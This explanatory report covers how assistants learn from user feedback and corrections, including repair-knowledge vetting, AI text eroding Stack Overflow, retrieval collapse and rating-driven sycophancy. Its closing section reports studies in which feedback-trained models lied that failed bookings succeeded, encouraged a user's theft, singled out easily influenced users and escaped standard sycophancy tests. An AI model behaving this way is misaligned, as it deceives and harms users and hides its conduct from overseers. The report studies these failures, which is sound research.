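|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents in the first 75 results | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Share of the first 8 results that were relevant | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
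| Helpfulness (model-graded, 0 to 1) | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap between the model's and people's citations | 9.7% | 11.2% | 13.4% |
| Correctness of responses | 85.1% | 86.8% | 88.2% |

Staff also used the new drafts 4.5 per cent more often. But the test cases came from the live labelling, which favours the version trained on the same kind of labels. Even the best version's citations overlapped little with a person's. If the model cites documents A and B and a person cites A, C and D, the overlap is one document out of four, or 25 per cent, and the best version averaged only about half that. With a larger model of 70 billion weights, Zhao and colleagues found mixed effects on helpfulness, though citations improved or held steady.

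In a later experiment on about 2,000 cases, the median times for the four judgments added up to nearly six minutes per case, or about an hour a day for someone labelling 11 cases. Zhao and colleagues say that the workers were still about as productive as colleagues who did no labelling. Delaying the labelling until after the conversation made little difference to the first three judgments, but for the fourth, missing knowledge, reviewers agreed with 76.5 per cent of labels made during the case and only 63.9 per cent of those made afterwards. People soon forget what they had to look up, so it is best to ask them while they are still working on the case.

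Staff preferences were a less reliable guide for training than the drafts staff used. When Airbnb trained on the drafts staff preferred, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the citation score fell from 12.3 to 10.9 per cent. When it kept only the preferred drafts that staff had also used, helpfulness rose less, to 0.718, but the citation score rose to 13.7 per cent. Staff have more reason to check an answer they are about to send to a customer than one they are comparing with another draft.

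### Assistants for machine repair

Repair assistants have to get right the details that differ between very similar machines. In the University of Turku master's thesis *Integrating a Knowledge-Grounded RAG Chatbot for Multi-Tenant Industrial Machinery Troubleshooting*, De Silva (2026) tested an assistant on this with the manuals of three water-jet cutters. The manuals use the same headings but often give different values. De Silva built the assistant with Fatman, a Finnish company whose software helps manufacturers manage their machines.

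The assistant answered all 45 test questions correctly when it searched only the manual for the relevant machine. When it could search all three manuals, it answered 35 correctly, including nine of the 15 questions worded to fit any of the machines. The wrong answers were fluent and technically plausible, so a technician new to the machine might not have spotted them. When De Silva gave the assistant the identifier of a machine it had no manual for, it replied that it had found no documentation and did not give figures from a similar model.

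De Silva also planted six wrong values in the search index to test corrections. When an expert submits a correction, the system adds it to the faulty passage under the heading "EXPERT CORRECTION" and leaves the original text in place. It also stores the correction as a separate entry, which a second search looks for. All six corrections worked, after about 12 seconds on average, and the assistant still answered 24 unrelated questions correctly.

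Putting the correction right next to the error may help with a problem Pelc and colleagues found at Intel, where the assistant often failed to use corrections it had retrieved. They stored 210 written comments from a year of complaints in a separate index, then asked 80 reworded versions of the original questions. The search found a relevant comment for 95 per cent of the questions, but the assistant used it in only 61 per cent of its answers. One user had pointed out that a manufacturer used models a and b but not c, and the assistant still included c. Intel's system also gave every comment the same weight, regardless of its age or its author's expertise.

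Each of De Silva's six corrections was a single number with one right answer, which makes them easier than the E-41 correction, where the right advice depends on the connector type. Passages also grow with every correction. De Silva did not test what happens when two experts disagree. The assistant has not been in everyday use, so the thesis shows that the method can work but not how much technicians gain from it.

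Bosch has tried its assistant on a working production line. *SuSi-RAG* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the assistant compares a technician's question with past maintenance records field by field. A language model first extracts details such as the station, the error code and a description of the fault. Codes score 1 if they match exactly and 0 otherwise, while descriptions score by similarity in meaning. Experts set each field's weight: 0.40 for the description, 0.15 each for the component and the error code, and 0.10 each for the station, the process and the production line. A senior engineer's record counts no more than a beginner's, because the weights apply only to fields.

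If a record lacks some fields, the software scales up the weights of the others to make up for it. It also lowers the score of records that have little in common with the question:

final score = weighted total / (1 + 1/m − 1/n)

Here n is the number of fields in the record and m is the number of those that the question mentions.

Suppose a technician at station 7 reports E-41 and says the pump trips after washdown. A record of a connector repair at another station has the same code and a description with a similarity of 0.8, so its weighted total is 0.40 × 0.8 + 0.15 = 0.47. A record of a sensor replacement at station 7 also has the same code, but its similarity is 0.4, so its total is 0.16 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.41. Both records have all six fields, and the question mentions three of them, so the software divides both totals by 1.17. The connector record ranks higher, with 0.40 against 0.35.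 The system then combines this ranking with two others, one from a keyword search and one from a model that processes the question and the record together.

On 26 test questions, SuSi-RAG ranked the right record first 25 times, compared with 16 times for Bosch's earlier assistant. Without the two extra rankings, it ranked the right record first 18 times, so the field-by-field comparison may have contributed little by itself. Nobody tested the experts' weights separately. A domain expert also graded answers to 23 of the questions, and the new system earned 84.1 per cent of the possible marks, up from 44.9 per cent. With so few questions, the exact size of either gain is uncertain, but an improvement of nine questions with no new failures is unlikely to be luck.

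Over eight months on the production line, the assistant gave 10,664 answers. Users flagged 529 of them, and maintenance experts confirmed that 400 of those were wrong. About three-quarters of the flags were justified, so flags are worth investigating but too unreliable to act on automatically. Bosch staff handle them manually by loading missing records, correcting existing ones or adding a new model answer.

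The 400 flagged errors are 3.75 per cent of all answers, but nobody checked the answers that users didn't flag. Zhang and colleagues at Bosch therefore call 96.25 per cent an upper bound on accuracy. The real figure is probably much lower, given that Adobe's users overlooked many errors and that SuSi-RAG earned only 84.1 per cent of the marks in Bosch's own test. If users flagged one wrong answer in four, 1,600 answers were wrong, or 15 per cent of the total. Bosch also gives no figures for repair time or downtime, so it is unclear whether the machines ran any better.

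### Vetting the E-41 correction

The technician noted, "E-41 was a corroded connector, the sensor was fine". The senior engineer must check several things before an assistant repeats this to other people.

The engineer should first check whether the knowledge base already has an entry on the subject. Eureka's validators reviewed every tip and still ended up with many duplicates. If she finds an older entry about corrosion, she should add to it, because the assistant could combine two slightly different entries badly. Three separate reports of a corroded connector are also stronger evidence than one, unless the later technicians were repeating what the assistant had told them.

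She then establishes which machines the advice covers. The model name may not be enough if the manufacturer changed the connector partway through production, in which case the entry needs a hardware revision or a range of serial numbers. De Silva's results suggest that the search should use these details to exclude entries for other machines. If the details appear only as a note in the text, the search may return advice for the wrong machine and the assistant may use it.

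The evidence for the correction is good but incomplete, because moving a loose cable can also clear a fault for a while. Refitting the old sensor would show whether it was faulty, and a check a month later would show whether the repair had lasted.

Opening a cable housing on a pump that people hose down can be dangerous, so someone responsible for electrical safety must also approve the procedure. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) notes that language models can give convincing but wrong technical answers, which may lead to unsafe actions during a repair. An assistant that shortens the entry might drop the instruction to disconnect the power. The warning should therefore be in the same sentence as the action, and for serious hazards the assistant should show the approved text word for word.

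Finally, the entry needs an expiry date, because the manufacturer may switch to a sealed connector or publish a new procedure. De Silva proposes storing a period of validity with each correction so that the search can ignore old ones. The finished entry might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Applies to | Pumps with the unsealed connector, hardware revisions B and C |
| Symptom | E-41, often after washdown |
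| Test and action | Disconnect and lock out the power, then open the cable housing. If the connector is corroded, clean it before replacing the sensor. |
| Evidence | Fault returned with a new sensor, cleared after cleaning and stayed away for 30 days |
| Approval | Senior engineer for the diagnosis, electrical safety officer for the procedure |
| Review | In 12 months, or when the manufacturer changes the connector or the manual |

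### How many wrong tips get through

Suppose technicians submit 1,000 tips and 50 are wrong. A validator stops 80 per cent of the wrong tips, but also 5 per cent of the right ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 950 | 50 | 5.0% |
| Published | 902.5 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Rejected | 47.5 | 40 | 45.7% |

About 1.1 per cent of the published tips are wrong, a much smaller share than among the submissions. The validator seldom rejects a good tip, but more than half of the rejected tips were right because technicians submitted far more good tips than bad ones. Returning doubtful tips with a question, instead of rejecting them, would save some of the good ones and discourage fewer technicians from writing another.

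The result depends heavily on the quality of the submissions. If 200 of the 1,000 tips were wrong, the same validator would let through 40 wrong tips and 760 right ones, so 5 per cent of the published tips would be wrong. A second validator helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. Two engineers who learned from the same manual may both wrongly believe that E-41 means a bad sensor.

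Tips also go out of date. If changes to the machines made 5 per cent of the 902.5 good tips wrong within a year, that would add 45 wrong tips to the ten that the validator missed. The share of wrong tips would rise to 6 per cent, higher than before any vetting. If each tip has an expiry date, someone has to recheck it, but this adds to the validators' work.

These percentages give every tip equal weight, but technicians use some tips more often than others. One wrong tip about a common fault can do more harm than nine about rare ones, so validators with limited time should start with the entries the assistant retrieves most often.

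### Approved maintenance data

In aviation, mechanics can't rely on a validator's approval alone. Section 43.13 of the US federal aviation regulations requires them to use the methods in the manufacturer's current maintenance manual or instructions for continued airworthiness, or other methods acceptable to the Federal Aviation Administration. After a major repair, a repair station can return an aircraft to service only if the repair followed approved technical data.

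The European rules for maintenance organisations, known as Part-145, also require current maintenance data. Staff who find an inaccurate or ambiguous instruction must have it recorded and reported to its author. The organisation can modify task instructions only through a procedure in its official handbook. It must show that the change maintains or improves the standard of work, and must inform the holder of the design approval.

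A tip can still help a mechanic decide where to look. If E-41 appeared on an aircraft pump, the assistant could mention that colleagues had found corroded connectors and link to the manual's inspection procedure. The mechanic would inspect and clean the connector according to the manual or other acceptable data. If the manual had no suitable procedure, the finding should go to the manufacturer, which could add it to the next revision.

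These rules also limit how an assistant can store corrections. If software such as STACKFEED edited the manual, the mechanic would no longer be reading the manufacturer's current text. De Silva's method keeps the original wording but gives the expert's value priority over it. An aviation operator could not allow that without going through the official process. Keeping tips in a separate, clearly labelled collection avoids both problems.

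### Releasing and withdrawing changes at LinkedIn

Some wrong entries will get past any validator, so an operator also needs a quick way to withdraw them. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn does this for its customer support assistant. The assistant's knowledge base draws on LinkedIn's help articles, learning content and product documentation, and users' raw corrections are not added to it. The part that "evolves" is the prompt, which contains the model's instructions for using these sources.

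A language model writes a first set of prompts from LinkedIn's business rules. Software tests each prompt on a set of cases, keeps the best ones, combines pairs of them, makes small changes and tests the results. It rejects any prompt that breaks a business rule, however well it performs. In a trial on 30 cases, two rounds raised the best prompt's accuracy from 66.7 to 73.3 per cent, or two more correct answers.

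Automated graders provide most of the scores, so their mistakes can lead to worse prompts. The graders agreed with human labels 87 per cent of the time when they judged separately whether an answer was grounded in the sources, relevant and complete, but only 67 per cent of the time when they gave a single overall score. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have a smaller role, as one of several signs that a new version performs worse.

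LinkedIn keeps numbered versions of its prompts, search settings and content. Each content refresh creates a dated snapshot, and a pointer sets which snapshot the search uses, so the old text remains available. A new prompt or search setting has to pass tests against earlier cases before LinkedIn releases it in stages. LinkedIn first tries bigger changes in new services with few users. If quality falls, the system can return to the previous version. A company with such snapshots could withdraw a bad E-41 entry by restoring the previous day's knowledge base.

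Rollback isn't always fast enough. LinkedIn's search index once became polluted, and rebuilding it would have taken hours. The company restored service in minutes by redirecting questions to a pool of content it knew to be safe. This only works if the operator has set aside a safe collection beforehand.

For two weeks, LinkedIn randomly assigned its users to the new system or the old one, which had a handwritten prompt, a fixed search process and periodic human checks. The share of product and technical questions that the assistant resolved without a human rose from 33.7 to 42.7 per cent. For cancellations, it rose from 61.9 to 66.6 per cent. Some of the increase could come from customers who gave up before reaching a human, but satisfaction scores and thumbs ratings did not get worse. Each group had tens of thousands of conversations, so the increases are very unlikely to be due to chance.

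Wang and colleagues also report that the assistant sent 68.8 per cent of cases to the right support team, up from 38.2 per cent. That figure comes from a fixed set of 356 labelled cases, so it is weaker evidence about live traffic than the other two figures. The researchers changed the prompts, search and evaluation process together, so the experiment can't show how much the evolved prompts contributed.

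## Assistant-written text returns to forums and repair records, 2022 to 2026

A repair record is useful evidence because somebody worked on the machine. When an assistant drafts the record, the cause it names may come from the assistant instead. Suppose the assistant, following a page in the manual, attributes fault E-41 to a failed sensor. A technician replaces the sensor, and moving the cable in the process happens to clear the fault for a few days. He accepts the assistant's draft of the case note, "E-41 caused by failed sensor, sensor replaced, pump running", and closes the case. When the next technician asks about E-41, the search returns both this note and the manual page, so the assistant now has two sources that list the sensor as the cause. A year later it may have twenty such notes that all repeat one page of the manual, though nobody lied and a busy reviewer could reasonably have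 approved each one.

The same thing can happen on a public forum when people paste in a chatbot's answers. Stack Overflow faced this within days of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

### Stack Overflow bans AI answers

In early December 2022, Stack Overflow's moderators temporarily banned answers written by ChatGPT. Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quotes them as saying that the answers were often wrong but "typically look like they might be good". The answers were also very easy to produce, and many of the people posting them could not or would not check them first. Volunteers had to check them instead, and refuting an answer took far longer than pasting it.

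Early research supported the moderators. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) found errors in more than half of ChatGPT's answers to questions from the site. People in its user study generally preferred human answers, but sometimes chose a wrong ChatGPT answer because it was well written and sounded confident. Current models are much better at programming, so that error rate is out of date.

In May 2023 the company that runs Stack Overflow told moderators to stop removing most AI-written posts. It argued that neither the moderators' intuition nor the available detectors could reliably identify them, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023). Moderators went on strike in June, warning that AI text presented as users' own work would "drive the value of the sites to zero". *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025)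 traces the strike partly to older anger at the company for making decisions without its volunteers. After negotiations, the company let moderators remove AI-written posts again (*AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, 2024).

The company was right that detection is hard. *SOGPTSpotter* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that compares each answer with one that ChatGPT writes to the same question. The researchers ran it on 50,000 answers posted between the launch of ChatGPT and April 2024, and it flagged 146, or 0.3 per cent. They proposed 50 of these for removal by replacing each answer's text with a statement that it was AI-generated. Reviewers agreed to 47, but they had seen the researchers' conclusion before deciding.

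People probably posted more AI text than the 0.3 per cent figure suggests. The detector was less reliable on short answers, the researchers had not trained it on answers that a person had partly rewritten, and moderators may already have deleted the obvious cases. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that 5 per cent of new English Wikipedia articles are AI-generated, often of lower quality and with invented references.

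### Separating AI from the earlier decline

Far fewer people now write the posts that could correct such mistakes. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) lists 1,336,266 new questions in 2022 and 108,981 in 2025. The July 2026 total of 1,442 is down from 207,204 in March 2014, the site's busiest month.

This decline began before ChatGPT. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates it to around 2014, although the yearly number of questions peaked in 2016 at 2.18 million. The site had a reputation for hostility to beginners. In a sample of 968 posts by new users, 49 per cent met obstacles such as closure, no response or unexplained negative scores. From 2016 to 2022, questions fell by an average of about 8 per cent a year. At that rate, the site would have received about a million questions in 2025, nearly ten times as many as it did.

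Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, made a more careful comparison by fitting a trend to the two years before ChatGPT's launch and extending it. Three years after the launch, questions about 30 programming languages were about 80 per cent below that trend. This method also attributes to AI the effects of any other changes after November 2022. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) had reduced that problem by comparing Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect, including its Russian and Chinese counterparts. Posting on Stack Overflow fell by 15.6 per cent relative to those sites in about half a year, and the gap was still growing. Together, the two studies make it very likely that AI caused much of the fall, but they do not establish exactly how much.

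*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found no fall in help-seeking after the launch in communities whose questions a chatbot could answer, and its margin of error rules out a drop of more than 3.4 per cent. Questions on Ethereum Stack Exchange, a site for blockchain developers, fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the median wait for a first answer rose from 3.35 to 12.83 hours. But the cryptocurrency market slumped at the same time, and an earlier slump had already cut questions by 64 per cent. According to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026), the site had also been losing experts for years before assistants arrived.

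The questions that remain are harder. When Han and colleagues had a language model sort Stack Overflow's questions about Python, the share it classed as advanced rose from 15 to 53.8 per cent over five years, and the share of basic questions fell from about a third to 6.7 per cent. They conclude that complex knowledge persists while easy knowledge erodes. But the number of advanced questions may still have fallen, because the total is much smaller. If the old trend would have produced 100 questions, 15 of them advanced, a shortfall of 80 per cent leaves 20 questions, about 11 of them advanced. This calculation is rough, since the shares come from Python and the shortfall from 30 languages, but it suggests that the site is losing hard questions too, though more slowly than easy ones.

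Findings differ on which users are leaving. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors, which found that high-reputation users were disproportionately likely to withdraw. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarises earlier research that found the decline concentrated among newer users. Both findings could be right if beginners mostly stopped asking questions and experts mostly stopped answering them.

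In an October 2026 statement reprinted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), Stack Overflow says that reports of its death are exaggerated and that developers still visit the site to verify AI-generated answers. Checking answers this way works only if the post they find wasn't also written by an assistant.

### Search results fill with model-written text

Research from 2024 found that *neural retrievers*, which search by meaning, ranked model-written passages above human-written passages with the same meaning. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) traces this to training. A retriever learns from examples of relevant and irrelevant passages. If the relevant ones tend to share a style, the retriever can learn to favor that style, and model-written text may share it. Keyword searches show a less consistent pattern, according to *How Do LLM-Generated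 Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, measured how AI-written web pages affect answers. They collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions. A small language model then combined some of those pages into new articles, using keywords that would help them rank well. The researchers added one article per question in each of 20 rounds, until two-thirds of the collection was AI-written. They tested a keyword search and a language model that ranks pages by meaning.

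| AI-written share of the collection | 0% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written share of the top ten, keyword search | 0% | 43% | 68% | 81% |
| AI-written share of the top ten, language model | 0% | 45% | 76% | 80% |
| Correct answers, keyword search | 68.2% | 69.5% | 69.1% | 67.7% |
| Correct answers, language model | 68.4% | 70.2% | 70.9% | 70.2% |

The AI-written articles made up more than their share of the top ten, yet accuracy hardly changed. One reason is that about 67 per cent of them contained the right answer, compared with 52 per cent of the original pages, probably because each article drew on several pages.

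Yu and colleagues call this state "deceptively healthy" because the sources behind the answers have become less varied. That is plausible, but they inferred the loss of variety from the share of AI-written text and did not count how many different facts or views survived. They also wrote every article from the original web pages, not from other articles, so errors could not build up from round to round.

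In a second test, the articles contained deliberate errors. The language model kept almost all of these articles out of the top ten, but with keyword search they held 19 per cent of the top-ten places by the end of the test. Good ranking can therefore remove some bad text, but it is less likely to remove a case note about a failed sensor if the note agrees with the manual.

### An assistant that reads its own answers

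Copies did build up in the experiments that Druck and Smith (2026), of the marketing firm Graphite, describe in *RAG Collapse*. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of retrieved text.) The experiments used 1,019 questions with no single right answer, such as who the best streamers on the video site Twitch are, and started with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited.

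In each round, a model answered a question ten times using a set of pages. In one version of the experiment, the model then expanded one of its answers into an article, which replaced one of the pages. In a more realistic version, the article joined a growing pool, and a search selected what the model read next. A third version replaced every page at once. The researchers counted answers as collapsed when all ten named the same things or, for questions that didn't ask for a list, when every pair they compared had the same meaning.

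Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6 per cent ended in collapse. In the largest test of the search version, the answers to 7 per cent of 742 list questions had collapsed at the start, rising to 74 per cent by the end. The answers did not collapse when the researchers added no articles.

At first, the ten Twitch answers varied. The streamer xQc was in five, and Ninja was in many. After five rounds, every streamer was in all ten answers or in none. xQc was in all ten, and Ninja had disappeared. When the researchers repeated the simulation, different streamers remained each time, so the result depended heavily on chance.

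This kind of convergence would also hide uncertainty from a technician. If an assistant attributes a pump fault to the sensor on Monday and to the connector on Tuesday, she can tell that the diagnosis is uncertain. If it has processed enough of its own notes to name the sensor every time, its answers look more certain without any new evidence about the pump.

A single article written by the model itself was often enough to start the process. When one was available, the model cited it 38.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.4 per cent for other AI-written pages and 7.4 per cent for human-written ones. The model's own articles answered the questions more directly, but even among pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, it cited its own 38.2 per cent of the time and other pages 13.3 per cent. The experiment can't show whether the cause was the style or the fact that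 each article contained the answer the model already tended to give.

The simulations exaggerate the speed of any real collapse, because the model's own articles were the only new ones published. Druck and Smith didn't measure accuracy, which would mean little for questions of taste. AI-written text alone did not cause collapse. A detector classed about 40 per cent of the starting pages for list questions as at least partly AI-written, yet only about 3 per cent of those questions had collapsed before the model read its own work. The opportunity for collapse is growing, though, as the share of pages classed as at least partly AI-written among those ChatGPT cited for the researchers' questions rose from 38.9 per cent in January 2026 to 42.7 per cent in June.

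Repeated training on model output is a separate process, since it changes the weights instead of the documents. Druck and Smith explain it with a fair die, which has about a one in six chance of never showing a 2 in ten rolls. If that happens, a new die made to match those rolls can never show a 2. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models repeatedly trained on their own output lose rare words and ideas in much the same way, and eventually write text unlike the original. *Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, which found that developers can avoid this collapse by adding model output to the original human data instead of replacing that data.

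### A simple model of drift

None of these experiments measured errors accumulating in repair records. The following calculation is only an illustration, with invented rates, of how they could.

In each round, new entries replace the whole knowledge base. A share *r* of them comes from the assistant, which copies old entries and adds new errors at a rate *h*. The rest come from technicians' own findings, and a share *u* of those is wrong. If the share of wrong entries is now *e*, then in the next round:

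next e = r(e + h) + (1 − r)u

The error settles when the next value equals the present one, which gives:

e = u + rh/(1 − r)

Suppose 2 per cent of fresh findings are wrong and copying adds 1 percentage point of error. The knowledge base starts with only fresh entries.

| Share copied (r) | Start | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 20 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3% |
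| 0.9 | 2.0% | 2.9% | 5.7% | 7.9% | 9.9% | 11% |

The term r/(1 − r) is the average number of times the assistant has copied an entry since someone looked at a pump. This average is one at r = 0.5 and nine at r = 0.9, and each copy adds one percentage point of error. An operator who checked the knowledge base after one round would find 2.9 per cent of entries wrong and might see no reason to worry.

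The result depends most on the assumption that copying never removes an error. If technicians or the assistant corrected one in five wrong entries while copying them, the error at r = 0.9 would settle at 3.9 per cent instead of 11. The formula also lets an entry that is already wrong become wrong again, but fixing this only lowers the 11 per cent to about 10.

Replacing the whole knowledge base affects how fast the error rises more than where it settles. If the operator kept every old entry and only added new ones, the collection would have to grow about a thousandfold before the error rose halfway from 2 to 11 per cent. Keeping old entries slows the rise this much only if the assistant copies from old and new entries alike, and a search may favour the assistant's own. If the assistant wrote half the entries but they made up 76 per cent of search results, as in Yu and colleagues' test, the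 error would settle at 4.1 per cent instead of 3.

### Three remedies

In this model, raising the share of fresh evidence from 10 to 20 per cent lowers the final error from 11 to 6 per cent. Halving the error rate of fresh findings, which might take much more work, lowers the final error only to 10 per cent. A finding is fresh only if the technician checked something that could have proved the assistant wrong, for instance by refitting the old sensor. The decline of Stack Overflow raises the final error because it leaves fewer fresh answers to copy from.

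Labels on AI-written text help only if the software uses them. If it used them to stop the assistant from copying its own earlier entries, every copy would come directly from a technician's finding, and the error at r = 0.9 would settle at 2.9 per cent. If the labels missed one in five of the assistant's entries, the error would settle at about 4.5 per cent. It is best to add the label when the assistant drafts the note, rather than detect AI-written text later, because case notes are often short and Ma and colleagues' detector was less reliable on short text.

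The label should also identify the source of the claim, which may differ from the writer of the text. A technician's dictated account of a corroded connector is still new evidence after an assistant tidies up the wording. But when a technician retypes the assistant's diagnosis, the record only repeats the assistant's claim, even though a person wrote it. Druck and Smith make a similar point about writers who take the substance of an article from ChatGPT and write the text themselves. No detector of AI prose would catch those articles. The researchers suggest filtering out AI-written pages and near-duplicates, but they have not tested either remedy.

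Not counting copies as confirmation leaves the wrong entries in place but keeps them from outweighing better evidence. In the earlier example, which used the arithmetic of Raj's maintenance system, three old work orders gave the sensor a weight of 1.8, and a verified statement gave the connector 2.0. A fourth work order blaming the sensor, with a confidence of 0.6, would raise the sensor to 2.4 and put it back in first place, even if the assistant had drafted that order from the other three. To prevent this, the software has to record which entries the assistant read before drafting a note, and count all notes that trace back to one repair as one piece of evidence. A later check on the pump should still count separately, whoever suggested the repair.

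## User ratings train a model to please, 2024 to 2025

When a technician accepts a case note that blames the sensor, someone can check that claim against the pump, but her thumbs-up on the assistant's answer records only that she liked it. Companies still have good reason to train on such ratings, which cost nothing to collect and come from the people who use the assistant. In 2024 researchers warned that a model trained this way could learn to flatter and deceive. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on users' ratings to the training of ChatGPT's main model, then withdrew the updated model within days because its answers were too agreeable.

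### From a thumbs-up to a reward

Training needs a score for every answer the model tries, but users rate few answers and can't rate one that nobody has seen. Developers therefore train a reward model to predict the ratings. Meta did this with the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users can add to replies from Meta AI. Han, Chen and colleagues report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) that only about 0.1 per cent of replies received a heart. They collected a million replies, including 100,000 with a heart, and trained a small language model to estimate how likely a reply was to get one.

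In *reinforcement learning*, the assistant's model then writes answers to many questions, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically how this training can lead a model to flatter people without being told to. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and *sycophancy* is agreeing with users even when the facts or good judgment are against them.) Sycophancy increases when agreeable answers are more common among the model's highest-scoring answers than among its answers overall. For example, if a model agrees with a user's false belief in 20 per cent of its answers but in 40 per cent of its best-scoring ones, training that favours the best-scoring answers will make agreement more common.

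Even honest ratings can reward a wrong answer, because users often rate a reply before they know whether it works, as people do when they accept an answer on a forum. Suppose the technician has just fitted a new sensor and asks whether that will cure fault E-41. If the assistant replies "Yes, the sensor is the usual cause", she can go home, whereas "Not necessarily, check the connector too" means another hour of work. She may well rate the first answer higher even though it is wrong. Meta's reward model had a related weakness in distinguishing factual replies from false ones.

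### When the wrong answer wins

Developers usually combine user ratings with other reward signals. Suppose the primary reward, based on expert judgments, gives the connector answer 0.9 and the sensor answer 0.6, because the sensor answer is plausible and clearly written. The predicted user ratings are 0.4 for the connector answer and 0.9 for the sensor answer. If user ratings carry a share *w* of the weight, the total is:

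score = (1 − w) × primary reward + w × user rating

| Weight of user ratings | Correct but unwelcome answer | Agreeable wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 37.5% | 0.7125 | 0.7125 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The correct answer leads by 0.3 on the primary reward and trails by 0.5 on user ratings. The totals are equal when *w* is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5 per cent, and training favours the wrong answer when *w* is higher.

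The threshold falls when the primary reward gives the right and wrong answers closer scores. If the wrong answer scored 0.85 instead of 0.6, user ratings could reverse the order with only about 9 per cent of the weight. A weight that is safe for arithmetic, where the primary reward can be very accurate, may be too high for personal advice or an obscure pump fault.

### The 2024 experiments

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far a model would go to get good ratings. They used language models to play the users and to rate each reply from 1 to 10. Another model wrote about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

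- A user describes a problem such as gambling and hopes for encouragement to continue.
- A user asks the assistant to book something, but the booking software fails, which the user can't see.
- A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.
- A user asks a political question that reveals the user's own opinion.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. After each round of conversations, they treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model on them using KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization). Many preference-tuning methods need two answers to the same question, but KTO can learn from separate good and bad examples, such as thumbs ratings. The researchers repeated the process with the updated model until ratings stopped rising.

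Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking failed, the model told users it had succeeded, carried on as if nothing had happened, or tried to talk them out of the trip. When a pharmacist with a gambling habit considered selling medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets, the model called the plan clever and gave advice on avoiding notice.

In these first tests, all the simulated users gave good ratings to bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for the conversations about personal problems, so they divided those users into two groups. One group rewarded encouragement and the other rewarded sound advice. The model could see notes describing the first group as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the second as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were easily influenced, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while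 giving everyone else appropriate advice, because this got the highest ratings.

The model treated easily influenced users differently even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In one version, easily influenced users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use the colour as its cue. In another, nothing in the opening situation distinguished the groups, so the model had to infer the type of user from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with easily influenced users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

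The researchers tried two safeguards. The first was to mix in standard safety examples, which did little to reduce the harm even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data. The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every test. In the booking test, the filter stopped the model from learning to falsely claim success, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. Such discouragement is harder to catch, because a remark about bad weather in New York can be honest advice. Even where the filter detected most of the harmful replies, training on the borderline cases it let through could still teach the model to produce worse ones.

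Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to reveal the change. When 2 per cent of users were easily influenced, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples improved the test scores without removing much of the harmful behaviour, so a developer might have thought the problem was solved.

These experiments show what can happen, but not how often it would happen in real use. The users were all simulated, the researchers designed some of them to reward harm, and the booking software failed every time. But larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion weights, also learned harmful behaviour. These results suggest that in real use, ratings would teach models to exploit whatever earns approval, that the worst behaviour may reach only a few users, and that average scores may miss it.

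### Meta tries it on real users

Han and colleagues at Meta tested the first part of that forecast on the public. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights for predicted Love reactions. They randomly assigned users to one version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
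|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions from users | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | Baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28 per cent increase means about 1,280 per million replies instead of 1,000. The helpfulness score came from another reward model, so a 16 per cent drop doesn't mean that 16 per cent of answers got worse. But it is a large drop for a gain of 280 hearts per million replies. Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in the two versions trained on hearts.

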